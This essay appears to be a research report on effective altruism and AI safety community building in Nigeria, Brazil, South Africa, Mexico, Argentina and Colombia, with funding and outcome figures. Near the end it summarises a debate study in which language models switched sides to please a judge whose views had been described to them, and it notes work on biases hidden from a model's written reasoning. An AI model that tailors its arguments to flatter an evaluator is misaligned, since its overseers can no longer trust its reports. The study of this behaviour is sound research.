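The longest list records what people intended to do. Twenty-eight meant to found an organisation, 43 to start an EA group and 39 to start a project. If a quarter of the 28 had done so, EAGxNigeria would have cost less than $18,000 per new organisation, which would have been a bargain. But EA Nigeria doesn't seem to have published any follow-up on what these people did. It had already proposed suitable measures in Manifund's *One year stipend for EA Nigeria organizers*, an application for salaries, where it planned to count members who pursue impactful careers, run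 impactful projects or give effectively. But in its review of 2023, it left the detailed tracking of these outcomes to a CEA survey of members.

The same list suggests that many plans would fail. Fifty-three people intended to apply for a full-time job, while five intended to hire for one. Seventy-seven wanted to apply for a grant or scholarship, and nine wanted to find someone to fund. Some jobs and grants would come from outside the conference, but most of the people who could provide them were not in Abuja.

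The group itself has remained active. In February 2026, Elabi gave the first talk in a series by the South African community, which EA South Africa announced in *Lessons, Updates and Plans from the Effective Altruism Community in Nigeria* (2026). That July, EA Nigeria held its main event, a one-day summit at an Abuja hotel, according to the event's page, *EA Summit* (2026). In *My First EA Summit*, Nnadi (2026) described attending after several failed attempts. He had never met anyone from his own city who was involved in EA, but he met two at the summit and planned to start local meetups with them. He also wanted to promote 80,000 Hours' career advice in schools and universities. His one complaint was that attendees had to eat vegan food.

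### Giving where incomes are low

Charities Aid Foundation and African Philanthropy Forum's *Giving in Nigeria* (2025) found that 89% of respondents had given money in 2024, and that they had given 2.83% of their income on average. Both figures were the highest of the 101 countries surveyed. The money went in nearly equal parts to charities, religious causes and strangers in need. About half of respondents said they would be more likely to give if they knew more about a charity's results, which is close to what EA offers. The Nigerian sample was only 998 people, all surveyed online. Their answers were weighted to match the population, but this can't fully make up for leaving out people without internet access, many of whom are poor.

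The difficulty is the amount people are asked to give. In *Reflections on the $5 Minimum Donation Barrier*, Abdul (2025), who led the EA group at Ahmadu Bello University, described trying to make a small donation through Giving What We Can and finding that the minimum was $5. He put the average Nigerian wage at $130 to $150 a month and wrote that many students live on $20 to $50 a month, so $5 can cover a week's food or transport. A worker on the average wage who took the 10% pledge would give around $170 a year, which is less than EAGxNigeria spent on travel support per attendee. A churchgoer who already tithes would be pledging a second tenth of their income.

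Readers admired Abdul's generosity but disagreed about whether he should donate. One thought he would do more good by keeping the money so he could take more risks in his own life. Another answered that people need to form the habit of giving early. A Giving What We Can staff member suspected that card fees made tiny donations uneconomic and suggested that members of Abdul's group pool their money. Someone else pointed out that PayPal accepts one-dollar donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, and Abdul successfully donated this way.

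Several readers suggested giving locally instead. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell exist largely because a donor in California doesn't know whom to trust in Kano. A student in Kano may know which family is in trouble and which school is good, and such needs are too small or too urgent for an evaluator to assess. This is a reasonable argument for cash gifts to neighbours. It is weaker for medicine, because a donor can know people in a village without knowing which of two treatments saves more children.

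Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked whether someone in Nigeria would visit three HIV clinics to find out if they were open and still had medicine. The United States had just frozen and cancelled much of its foreign aid, and she couldn't find out what was happening locally. Abdul offered to go. He could spend a few hours and some bus fares to provide information that a wealthy donor in London would find hard to get.

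EA Nigeria has therefore put most of its effort into careers. Elabi defended this on Manifund when a commenter, Tony Gao, asked whether a country with an income of about $2,000 per person shouldn't concentrate on its own development. Elabi answered that Nigeria's main problem was short-sighted management of its resources, and that EA teaches people to think further ahead. Gao replied that fixing this takes power, which an EA group doesn't have. Elabi said that some members already worked in government and might later become leaders there. He named no decision that any of them had changed, so Gao's objection still stands, though changing one would be a lot to ask of people early in their careers.

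The postgraduates at Plateau State University took a similar view after reading William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. In *Doing Good Better in a Low-Resource Context*, they applied the book's questions more to public spending than to donations. Nigerian governments, they wrote, often measure success by the money spent or the number of projects completed, and should ask how much each naira improves people's lives. They also saw three difficulties with using EA in Nigeria. There is often no reliable data for comparing programmes. Trust, justice and peace are hard to measure. And corruption or a weak state can ruin a programme that worked well in a trial, so institutions may need to be reformed first.

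Evaluating local charities would be another way to help without much money. EA Nigeria considered raising funds for effective charities in 2024 but planned to rely on recommendations from GiveWell and similar organisations, since it didn't expect to do its own research. In neighbouring Cameroon, aid workers started an EA group in 2021, then founded a charity to steer local organisations towards more effective work and ran a contest to compare them. They concluded that the typical local charity probably helps far fewer people than outsiders imagine. If they are right, it matters a great deal which Cameroonian charity a donor chooses.

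### What holds members back

Before either of the Abuja conferences, Yusuf wrote about why Africans who become interested in EA often get no further. Recent graduates and people early in their careers showed the most interest, followed by students, while senior professionals showed hardly any. The group therefore attracted people who had most of their careers ahead of them but little money or authority.

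He thought a lack of commitment was one of the main problems. Graduates who wanted a more useful career didn't finish learning about the problems they might work on, or never made a plan. When he asked why, they mentioned jobs that took up their days, poor internet access and the difficulty of getting visas for training abroad. By their account, much of the problem was a lack of time and money, which urging them to be more committed wouldn't fix.

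Lack of confidence was another problem. Some members thought large problems were for people much further along in their careers, and fear of rejection kept others from applying. Members with the same interests often worked alone when they could have helped each other. Yusuf also found some members slow to change their minds about which problems matter most, especially members with little time to read about new ones. This may not be a fault, since a Nigerian doctor who still prefers maternal health after eight weeks of EA reading may have good reasons.

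Yusuf wanted more training designed for Africans, with stipends for time and internet costs, as well as remote internships and regional conferences. He gave the ILINA Program in Kenya as an example of such training. EA-backed charities in Africa hire most of their staff from outside the movement, and he feared that these employees would drift from its principles if the founders left. He argued to funders that local members could take over and would cost less than foreigners. But the charities may already be hiring well. Nurses and logistics managers can be good at their jobs without knowing about effective altruism, and Yusuf gave no example of a charity that had drifted in this way.

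The conferences have since met one of his requests. They can introduce members to each other, as they did for Nnadi, but a two- or three-day event in Abuja won't give graduates with day jobs more time to study.

### Teaching AI safety

Effective Altruism Nigeria lists its causes on the EA Forum as health care, education, poverty, climate change, animal welfare and better decision-making in institutions. AI isn't on the list, but the group has never excluded it. EAGxNigeria had sessions on AI safety, and BlueDot Impact held an AI meetup in Abuja the day before the 2026 summit. Abdul, the student who wanted to donate less than $5, has been training in AI governance and technical safety.

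Yusuf has moved in the same direction. In June 2024 he launched the Tech Governance Project, which works on the risks of AI and biotechnology in Africa. Yusuf (2024) reported in *Introducing Tech Governance Project* that it had received $58,000 in seed money from an AI safety fund, six times what Open Philanthropy gave EA Nigeria later that year. He may well have chosen the work for its own sake, but other Nigerian organisers will have noticed which kind of project raises more money.

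Other small efforts have appeared alongside his. AI Safety Hub Nigeria describes itself as the country's central AI safety organisation. Manifund's *A pilot to build policy and technical capacity* proposes a year-long project, starting in Nigeria, to train a few AI governance fellows and write risk assessments for policymakers. Another group, AI Safety Nigeria, runs courses.

Anthonio Oladimeji, who takes part in that third group, lives in Ibadan, where he builds AI tools for clinics and for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin. He also holds an appointment under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. He described the group's work in a 2026 post on the EA Forum. The group's courses introduce researchers, policymakers and practitioners to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), failures of human oversight,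 and catastrophic risk. He wrote that most participants had not encountered these ideas before and consistently asked why nobody had introduced them sooner.

He gave three reasons why safety researchers elsewhere should care. First, companies train their models largely on Western texts and the judgments of Western raters, so the models learn ideas about mental distress or good manners that are often wrong in West Africa. He considers this a failure of alignment because it concerns whose values a system adopts. Second, where regulators are weak, AI could gradually erode human control through surveillance and disinformation. Third, African delegates are helping to set international rules for AI with little technical support and almost no exposure to safety research.

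In the comments, a reader asked about an article by Leicht that advised middle powers such as Canada to pursue their national interest in AI instead of global governance. Oladimeji replied that something similar worked in Nigeria. When he talked to officials about existential risk, they found it abstract, Western and somebody else's problem. They responded at once to economic sovereignty, the fear that AI would take Nigerians' jobs and data while the profits went to San Francisco. He compared this to being colonised a second time.

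This first-hand account is useful, but it doesn't say how many officials he spoke to, which ministries they worked in or whether any of them did anything afterwards. He also reports that people on the courses welcome the same ideas that fail to interest officials. Both could be true, since people who join a course on AI safety have chosen to hear about it. If so, Nigerians don't all react to existential risk in the same way, and an organiser would need to know the audience before choosing the message.

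Other sources support part of what he says. Araujo described a similar reaction to talk of future generations. *Towards Tech Self-Determination* (Timcke, 2024) argues for an African AI safety institute because Africa imports almost all its digital technology, along with technical standards that act as a kind of hidden regulation. When Yusuf announced his project, one reader immediately asked what he would do about foreign companies that exploit African data. But none of these people was a Nigerian official. Yusuf's team reviewed AI governance across Africa and found that most efforts dealt with privacy, discrimination and security, while digital sovereignty got less attention. Officials may care about sovereignty but not have turned it into policy, or they may only be agreeing out of politeness in meetings.

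Oladimeji's knowledge of the field had gaps too. He wrote that the people working on AI safety in Africa could be counted on two hands. Readers pointed him to several organisations, including one centre he hadn't heard of, and he readily agreed that more was going on than it appeared from outside.

What officials do once they are interested also matters. Oladimeji thinks national interest and global safety support each other, because an official who understands misuse and loss of oversight will protect Nigerians better and contribute more at the ITU. This holds for some policies, such as requiring tests before a hospital uses a foreign model. But a government that mainly fears losing money to San Francisco might sensibly build its own models or attract data centres, and do nothing about catastrophic risk. Araujo had the same worry about developing countries in general.

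Yusuf's project tries to combine the two concerns in one set of demands. Its goal is for African governments to use international meetings to press the United States and China to slow their AI race, for example by making AI developers liable for harm. The governments would also ask for joint monitoring of AI systems, controls on AI that could help build weapons of mass destruction, and a share of the benefits from advanced AI. The last demand would give officials who care only about those benefits a reason to attend.

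The African Union's AI strategy, which Yusuf cites, says that the important discussions take place in distant and expensive cities, that African governments often don't hear about them, and that many African experts attend on behalf of institutions elsewhere. One reader doubted that the project would achieve much even with better access, because African leaders seldom carry out the many policy recommendations they receive. Yusuf replied that his AI work mainly aimed to get Africans into the forums where countries set the limits, and that putting rules into practice at home was "a problem of its own".

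## Brazil: Condor Camp and its South African edition

Condor Camp picked a few very able university students, unlike EA Nigeria, which welcomed almost anyone who showed interest and came to AI late. The camp's organisers paid for the students to spend about a week together and tried to steer them first towards work on existential risks in general and later towards AI safety. The camp became one of the two best-known programmes of this kind in Latin America, both of which have since closed.

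Renan Araujo, the camp's co-founder and later its adviser, is a lawyer who worked on criminal justice reform before he turned to AI policy. He describes the camp's aim as giving talented Brazilians the skills and connections to work on AI governance, and making the field more international. The camp also had ties to an older EA community through Arruda, who co-founded EA São Paulo in 2015, helps to coordinate EA Brazil, and worked on community strategy for Condor Initiative, the organisation behind the camps.

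### Who came, and what they did for a week

Condor Camp looked for students who were curious about AI safety but had no clear route into it. It also said it would favour students who were new to the field, because a camp could change them most. These aims conflict a little, since students who are already curious may find the field without help, while those who have never heard of it may forget about it after they go home.

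The third camp took place in Mexico City in February 2024, with 17 places for Brazilians. According to FGV's *Condor Camp*, seven of the 17 came from the School of Applied Mathematics at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), all on scholarships from the same FGV centre. A mathematics school is a sensible place to recruit, and seven friends can keep a group going after they get home. But with two fifths of the Brazilian students coming from one school, news of the camp probably spread largely by word of mouth, and many able Brazilians elsewhere will never have heard of it.

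Admissions figures from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps in several countries, give some idea of how selective such programmes are. Carolina Oliveira, who worked there, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that a typical bootcamp drew 130 to 150 applications. Staff interviewed about 40 people and accepted 20. They had added the roughly 15-minute interviews because applicants could now use a language model to write their applications, including the part about why they cared.

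At Condor's Mexico City camp, students attended lectures and workshops on alignment and governance, heard panels on careers, and could ask specialists questions at set hours. They also gave short talks and did exercises guided by a speaker. Each participant worked on a proposal for a project to finish after the camp. Two people from earlier camps returned, one as a mentor and the other as a facilitator. The students also went to a Latin American EA conference, where they met people who work on extreme poverty and pandemics, so a little of the older, broader programme remained.

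Condor helped ML4Good run a more technical course in Brazil that July. *ML4Good Brasil applications open* describes a ten-day bootcamp in which participants built GPT-2 (an early language model) from scratch and trained models on human feedback. Condor's own camp had more career advice and less coding. This suits students who are still deciding what to do, but those who have already decided would still need most of the technical training afterwards.

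A residential week is an expensive way to teach material that is mostly free online. Oliveira defended the expense by saying that ML4Good's founder had also tried hackathons, online courses and talks, and that the bootcamp had proved the cheapest way to get people to commit to AI safety full time. Like Kairos, she was judging her own organisation's product, and she gave no figures for the comparison. Still, it is plausible that a week with people who take an unusual career seriously influences participants in a way that a weekly video call doesn't.

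Condor also tried to stay in touch with its students afterwards, which ML4Good doesn't do apart from occasional meetups and updates. Two former participants wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, and started a class on it in FGV's bachelor's degree in AI. If the class is still running, students can take it even if no more camps are held.

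### The grants

Open Philanthropy provided most of Condor's publicly known funding. Its *Condor Camp* (2023) records a grant of $301,197 in June 2023 for a summer programme in which Brazilian students would discuss existential risk. Open Philanthropy added $652,465 in 2024, bringing the total to $953,662, about a hundred times what it gave EA Nigeria. Condor's money came from Open Philanthropy's programme for catastrophic risks, while EA Nigeria's came from a different programme.

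The cost per student is hard to estimate. Condor's South African camp cost about $61,000, and the two grants would have paid for fifteen camps at that price. By the time Condor planned that camp, it had held three Brazilian camps, the ML4Good bootcamp and some shorter programmes. Unless the earlier camps were far more expensive, more than half of the grant money must have gone on salaries and other activities, or remained unspent when Condor closed.

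### What the Brazilian alumni reported

Condor surveyed the students from its second camp after 12 months and those from its third after six. Seventy per cent replied, which is good for a survey of this kind. The middle column below gives Condor's published results. The last column shows how far each would fall if the percentages refer only to those who replied and none of the other students had done the thing listed.

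| Outcome | Published share | If no non-respondent did this |
|---|---|---|
| In an AI safety position | 4% | 3% |
| Engaged in AI safety research | 23% | 16% |
| Working on AI safety community building | 25% | 18% |
| Shifted towards an AI safety career | 32% | 22% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, but the truth is likely closer to it than to the opposite extreme, because people who have lost interest in a subject rarely fill in surveys about it.

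The published percentages also represent very few people. If the second camp was as large as the third, about 24 people replied, and 4% of them is one person. Condor gives two examples of an AI safety position, a research assistant at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, and a fellow at SPAR, so the figure may also include students from the first camp. Even then the number is very small, and most people wouldn't call a part-time SPAR fellowship a position. The research was respectable work for undergraduates, and included attempts to reproduce published results and a project that applied optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, to AI safety.

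Selection bias is a harder problem. The students had applied to spend a week on AI risk, and Condor chose them partly for their interest, so they were already more likely than their classmates to end up in the field. ChatGPT had also just made AI the most talked-about subject in computing, and some of the 32% would have moved towards AI safety without the camp.

Condor tried to address this by asking participants at the latest camp how likely they would have been to achieve similar outcomes without it, and 82% said unlikely or very unlikely. This is weak evidence in the programme's favour, since it would have been a bad sign if most had said the opposite. But participants can't know how their year would have gone if the camp had turned them down, and people are inclined to be generous to hosts who have just given them a free week and may recommend them for a job. It is also easy to take the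 question too literally. Hardly anyone would have ended up with exactly the same project and friends without the camp, but many might have reached the same career through one of BlueDot's online courses. A student at FGV whom Condor rejected could also have heard about AI safety from seven classmates.

Condor could have gotten a better comparison group with little effort by following up with the applicants it rejected. ML4Good, for example, interviews and then rejects about 20 people for each bootcamp, and they resemble the 20 it accepts much more closely than ordinary students do.

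Based on the published evidence, the camp seems to have helped a handful of people do real work in AI safety soon afterwards. The other figures mostly measure interest, much of which the students already had when they applied.

### The South African camp

In 2024 Condor proposed to take the same model to South Africa. It planned seven full days with 22 students and 13 speakers, volunteers and organisers, on a budget of about $70,000. Condor committed $50,000 of its own money and asked donors on Manifund for $25,000. The Manifund account of its director, Carmen Csilla Medina, shows $656 received for the project. The camp went ahead in November with 24 participants.

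Condor's application listed ways the camp might fail. Students might find the ideas too weird, or the camp might miss the best students, be unsuited to South Africa, or attract people who would have entered the field anyway. It might also interest students without getting them to do anything. To address this last risk, Condor planned for AI Safety Cape Town, a local group now called AI Safety South Africa, to take the students in after the camp, and for Condor itself to give out $8,000 in small grants for their projects.

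Medina reported total spending of $61,004, or about $2,540 per participant, but the items she listed add up to $66,436, or about $2,770 per participant. Neither figure includes salaries for Condor's own staff. ML4Good's bootcamps averaged about €30,000 for 20 people, or €1,500 each, including teachers' pay. Travel accounts for part of the difference. ML4Good gives each participant at most €180 for travel, while Condor spent nearly $11,000 on travel and transport for the whole camp.

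Medina said the final costs were well below the plan. But her list has no entry for the $8,000 in project grants, and without them the original budget would have been about $62,000. So either Condor paid the grants from another account, or much of the saving came from leaving them out.

#### Small numbers of people

Eight participants, a third of the total, applied for entry-level positions such as a fellowship at Anthropic. All eight passed the first screening and two reached later stages. Medina didn't report any offers. Applying is a better sign of intent than a survey answer about career plans. Passing a first screening suggests that Condor had found capable people, but it doesn't show that the week-long camp made them capable.

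Six participants were building AI safety groups, four at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and two at Stellenbosch, near Cape Town. Condor counted these as the first university groups of their kind. Neither was listed in the AISafety.com directory in March 2026, although they may have been overlooked or counted as part of AI Safety South Africa. Two participants had also taken part in evaluations for the British government's AI safety institute through AI Safety Cape Town. The local partner deserves much of the credit for that, and it could offer such work because it was still there after the camp ended.

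Condor asked participants before and after the camp what stood between them and a career in AI safety.

| Perceived barrier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 15 people (60%) | 8 people (32%) |
| Unclear career path | 11 people (44%) | 8 people (32%) |
| Lack of contacts | 11 people (44%) | 9 people (36%) |
| Funding | 5 people (20%) | 10 people (40%) |

These percentages are calculated as if 25 people responded both times, one more than attended. That error is trivial, but the final survey may have had only 18 respondents. Medina wrote that 83.33% of participants would recommend the camp and that seven people, or 38.89%, gave it three out of five when comparing it with similar programmes. Both percentages fit 18 respondents exactly. If only those 18 answered the question about barriers at the end, the final shares should be 44% for knowledge, 44% for career path, 50% for contacts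 and 56% for funding. Worry about knowledge would then have fallen much less, and worry about contacts would have risen.

Worry about funding rose even if fewer people answered, because twice as many named it. The most natural explanation is that students who arrived thinking they knew too little learned enough to see the next obstacle. They had spent a week hearing how people enter the field, which often involves months of unpaid or badly paid study and then competition for a few posts, most of them abroad. Some may also have become more serious about a career in AI safety, and so started to wonder who would pay for it.

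The missing grants therefore matter more than their size suggests. Shared equally, $8,000 would have given each participant about $333, which doesn't support anyone for long, but it was the only item in the budget aimed at the financial worry that grew. A week of lectures can teach participants a good deal but does almost nothing to help them pay rent, so a funder who pays for more camps without paying for what comes after them should expect the same result.

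The students rated the camp 4.71 out of 5 overall. The survey also showed a 12% increase in career goals related to AI safety, or about three people, which is modest for a programme that calls itself a career accelerator. Most of the students may already have had such goals when they arrived, in which case Condor had picked the curious students it wanted and had less to change.

### The AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City

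While Condor's Brazilian students were in Mexico City in February 2024, the AI Futures Fellowship was also running there. The fellowship was an eight-week research placement at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a local university. Angela Aristizábal and Jaime Fernandez, both from Colombia, ran it. Open Philanthropy gave Aristizábal $390,155 for the programme.

*Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (2023) invited applications from anywhere in the world, mostly from advanced students and recent PhDs, and required no background in machine learning. Each fellow would agree on a project with a mentor and normally write a research report. Mentors could work remotely and received $1,000 for about an hour a week. The fellowship therefore came at a later stage than Condor Camp, once a recruit had decided to try research. It was based in Latin America but was not mainly for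 Latin Americans.

During the fellowship, the organisers asked in *Coworking space in Mexico City* whether anyone wanted to share their office, so that they could keep it for future rounds. The office was in Condesa, an expensive district where many residents blame foreign remote workers for rising rents. Several Mexican members of the EA community objected. One pointed to public reviews that accused the building's operator of treating Mexicans badly. This commenter also said that locals had proposed their own shared office the year before, that Aristizábal had thought it unworkable, and that funders had then rejected it. The commenter added that others who had attended the fellowship were already calling the place Mexico's EA hub, while students at ITAM hadn't heard of the programme.

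Aristizábal replied that the fellowship was a university programme about AI and was never meant to build an EA community in Mexico. She said that most of her colleagues at ITAM were Mexican, that visitors had been very positive, and that she knew of no incident of discrimination. The office was also cheaper than it looked, she added, because a plainer one would have meant hiring someone for catering and events. She had subsidised places for people from poorer countries, who could get around Condesa comfortably without Spanish.

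Her first critic accepted most of this. She had no complaint about the fellowship using the office as its base, but she objected to advertising it on the EA Forum as a workspace for everyone in the field, when local members had already said they would feel unwelcome there. The critics seem right on this narrower point. A programme can reasonably choose its own office, but in a city with few such spaces, the foreign-funded one is likely to become the meeting place whether or not anyone intends it to. Another commenter asked for the post to be published in Spanish too, which would have been easy.

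### How the two programmes ended

The organisers in Mexico City had made their request with future rounds of the fellowship in mind, but they soon withdrew it, writing that their plans were "changing quickly". Condor was still expanding at the end of that year. Condor Camp's *Condor Global Southeast Asia* advertised a three-day camp in Singapore for 17 to 19 December 2024, free for participants aged 18 to 25, including travel and lodging.

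By 2026 both programmes had wound down. Neither Condor nor the fellowship's organisers seem to have published a date or a reason, so any explanation is partly a guess. Lack of money may have contributed, since Condor's appeal on Manifund failed, but Condor had received its largest grant that same year. Staffing may have mattered more. Araujo had moved to a research job at a policy institute and only advised the camp, and Medina reported that a colleague had left before the South African edition, so the local partners took on more of the operations. Condor also faced competition from ML4Good, which had a lower cost per person, was planning 12 bootcamps in a single year and was expanding into Southeast Asia. Araujo had also come to doubt how much difference such programmes make to the most talented students.

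The closure probably did less damage in South Africa, where the students had a local organisation to turn to, than in Brazil, where Condor itself had been the main source of follow-up for its alumni. Because of the closure, the surveys also stop at 12 months, before most of the students would have been old enough to hold a full-time research job. Condor spent $1,420 on assessing the South African camp. For a similar sum, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, could have someone write to all the alumni once more to find out how many now hold such jobs.

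## Buenos Aires and Bogotá: volunteer-run AI safety groups

With Condor Camp gone, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is probably the largest AI safety community in Latin America. Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo founded it in 2024 around the University of Buenos Aires, where Sprejer earned his degrees in physics, according to BAISH's *Our Team*. AI Safety Colombia, in Bogotá, is at an earlier stage and depends heavily on one part-time volunteer, Jose Gelves. Both groups have run mostly on small grants and volunteer work, whereas Condor had nearly a million dollars from a single funder.

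### From a first course to a first paper

BAISH's introductory course lasts 13 weeks instead of the usual eight. Participants meet on Friday afternoons, read for two or three hours a week at home, and finish with a small project of their own. BAISH gives a certificate to those who complete the project and attend seven of the nine sessions.

A more technical workshop meets on Tuesday afternoons. Members discuss a recent safety paper and then program its method, which BAISH estimates takes about five hours a week. This is a good exercise for beginners because making a method work soon shows them which steps they had misunderstood. Every other Thursday, members present whole papers to each other and put the recordings on YouTube. The course and the workshop both require good English, and all three activities take place during working hours. That suits students but would exclude many of the employed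 graduates who make up much of EA Nigeria's audience.

The next step is a research scholarship called AISAR, short for AI Safety Argentina. Scholars work 20 hours a week for six months and receive $600 a month plus a computing budget. Open Philanthropy recommended $77,000 for it in March 2025. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) names the organisers as Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé, who would match master's students and recent graduates with established researchers at the university's Institute of Computer Science. Arcuschin was also a fellow of MATS, a US programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. There he worked on a tool, described by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, that looks for biases that affect a model's decisions but don't appear in its written reasoning.

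Six scholars took part in the second half of 2025, and the next round has 15 places. Stipends for the first six would have come to $21,600, so most of the grant went to other expenses or remained for later. The stipend is modest, but Condor's South African students had no such support when they went home, more worried about money than when they arrived.

BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow*, a 2026 funding appeal, says that more than 80 people had taken its courses. Monthly social events drew 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers. The group claims it was instrumental in getting at least five members into full-time AI safety jobs, but the five include directors, and people committed enough to start such a group are the most likely to have found such jobs anyway. It also helped 20 members into outside fellowships and training. The programmes it lists total 25 places,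 eight of them at ML4Good's short bootcamps, so the total includes both a few days of training and months of research.

BAISH also lists seven works by its members from June to November 2025: three hackathon entries, two preprints, a workshop paper and a master's thesis. De Leo is an author of all three hackathon entries, one of which won an Apart Research contest by finding four ways around a proposed moratorium on superintelligent AI. Sprejer is an author of both preprints and the workshop paper, so only the thesis has no founder among its authors. The first AISAR scholars hadn't finished by then and may since have added to the list. So far, the list is better evidence that the two founders are productive than that other students can follow the same route.

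#### Two of the papers

One of the preprints, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), tests "debate", a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks a winner. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Earlier experiments mostly used questions with known answers and treated a debater as lying if it had to defend the wrong one. Carro, Mester and colleagues point out that a liar also has to disbelieve what they are saying.

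They therefore needed to know what each model "believed", in the limited sense of the answer it gave consistently. They put 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to four models five times each, then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer. The models then debated each other in pairs, with three turns each, in front of a weaker model.

Before some debates, the researchers described to a model a judge whose character conflicted with the model's view, and let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, which they rarely did without the description. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a clear advantage in five of the six pairings. All four models were more persuasive when they defended a view they already held. Yet when another model compared their arguments directly, it usually rated the arguments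 they made against their own views as clearer and more relevant.

Carro and colleagues see sincere debaters' advantage as support for debate. A less encouraging explanation is that the judge already agreed with those debaters. When a question was debated repeatedly, the judge chose the same side roughly 78% to 86% of the time, whoever was arguing. Models trained on similar text tend to have similar opinions, so a debater defending its own view may often have been defending the judge's as well. This would also explain how the better-argued side could lose. For future work, the researchers suggest measuring the judge's opinions beforehand, which would help separate the two explanations. They would also like to use human judges, since this experiment had none.

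Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, but a single grader can be erratic. In the workshop paper, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten graders, each scoring one quality such as truthfulness or clarity, and trained a small model to predict from the ten scores which answers people would like. A language model simulated these people by playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The small model's predictions explained about 58% of the variation in preferences, compared with 50% for a plain average of the scores. But fitting a straight line to simple scores already reached 54%, so about half of the improvement didn't require the more complicated model.

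That is a reasonable result for a workshop paper. Its authors worked in Buenos Aires, Bogotá, São Paulo and the United States, and most had a connection to Apart Research. Fernando Avalos, the author in Bogotá, has since died, and Gelves dedicated his account of the Bogotá hackathon to him.

### A weekend in Bogotá

Apart ran its Global South AI Safety Hackathon from 19 to 21 June 2026, with 17 sites across Latin America, Africa and Asia. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages. Local groups could adapt the format. In India, for instance, Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* advertised a co-working space in Bengaluru for all three days, while Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) advertised a single day at IIT Delhi.

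In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Gelves (2026) describes organizing the Colombian site in six weeks while working full-time. He is a political scientist and had never attended a hackathon. AI agents built the website, found WhatsApp groups where he could advertise, and helped him email about 50 professors. He also spent about $180 on LinkedIn advertisements, which brought in one application.

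In total, 179 people applied for about 40 places. Gelves asked each applicant what problem they would work on and how they would start, and he favoured those who already knew something about AI safety. He accepted around 60, expecting some to drop out. Thirty-three came on the Friday, and 25 of them submitted a total of 11 reports. The last day fell on a national election, and polling duty kept one of the strongest applicants away. Twelve people stayed until five in the morning to finish.

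The weekend cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee. Nearly half went to food, and $528 went to renting a house where people from other cities could also sleep. Apart paid for almost everything and covered the prizes and judging separately. Gelves and his helpers were unpaid. If he had worked 20 hours a week for six weeks and been paid at the rate of $3,000 a month that BAISH wants to offer full-time staff, the cost would still have been low, at about $170 per attendee.

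The Mexican sites were even cheaper. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) reports spending about $35 a head on 65 people in Mérida and Guadalajara, where universities and a state innovation centre lent rooms. The hackathons were for beginners, and none of the participants had done AI safety research before.

#### What the scores can show

Gelves published results for every site, using Apart's scores for all 216 submissions.

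| Site | Reports | In top 10% | In top 20% | Regional prizes | Honourable mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 11 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| São Paulo | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Da Nang | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cape Town | 14 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Harare | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bengaluru | 14 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Johannesburg | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
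| New Delhi | 21 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Florianópolis | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mérida | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hanoi | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guadalajara | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Santa Cruz, Bolivia | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dodoma | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lusaka | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bogotá did very well. A site with 11 reports of ordinary quality would place four or more in the top tenth by chance about one time in 50. With 17 sites, it is less surprising that one would be this lucky, but a better explanation is that Gelves chose people who came prepared from a pool of 179 applicants.

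The prizes are weaker evidence than the scores, because Apart set aside three of the six for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. Colombian teams took all three Latin American prizes, so they beat the other Latin American teams but not necessarily the teams in Vietnam or South Africa. The only report from Da Nang was in the top 5% overall but did not win a prize.

The rows add up to only 129 reports. The other 87 came from people elsewhere and include four of the six prizewinners, one of them from a team in Cali that took part remotely. About a dozen of the reports in the top tenth also came from this group, compared with six of the 118 from sites other than Bogotá. This doesn't show that sites are useless, because people who enter from home may be more experienced and have less need of one. But a house and free meals probably aren't what made Bogotá's reports good. The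 table is also approximate, since teams outside Bogotá reported their own location. It lists 14 reports for the two Mexican cities, while their organisers count 19, including remote participants.

A site may improve newcomers' motivation more than their scores. Sixteen of the 33 participants answered Apart's main survey afterwards. All 16 were satisfied, 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety work, and nine were continuing their project or starting a related one. If none of the 17 non-respondents were doing either, those last two groups would make up 42% and 27% of all participants. Gelves advises treating the career result with caution.

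#### Drones and biased reasoning

One of Bogotá's two winning entries was Coldron, by Leonardo Parraga, Angie Giraldo and Victor Gelves. It is an open dataset of attacks that illegal armed groups in Colombia have made with modified commercial drones, and an analysis of how to govern such drones. The groups have used drones for surveillance since 2018 and put explosives on them since 2019, according to UNMAS Colombia (2026), the country office of the UN's mine-clearance service.

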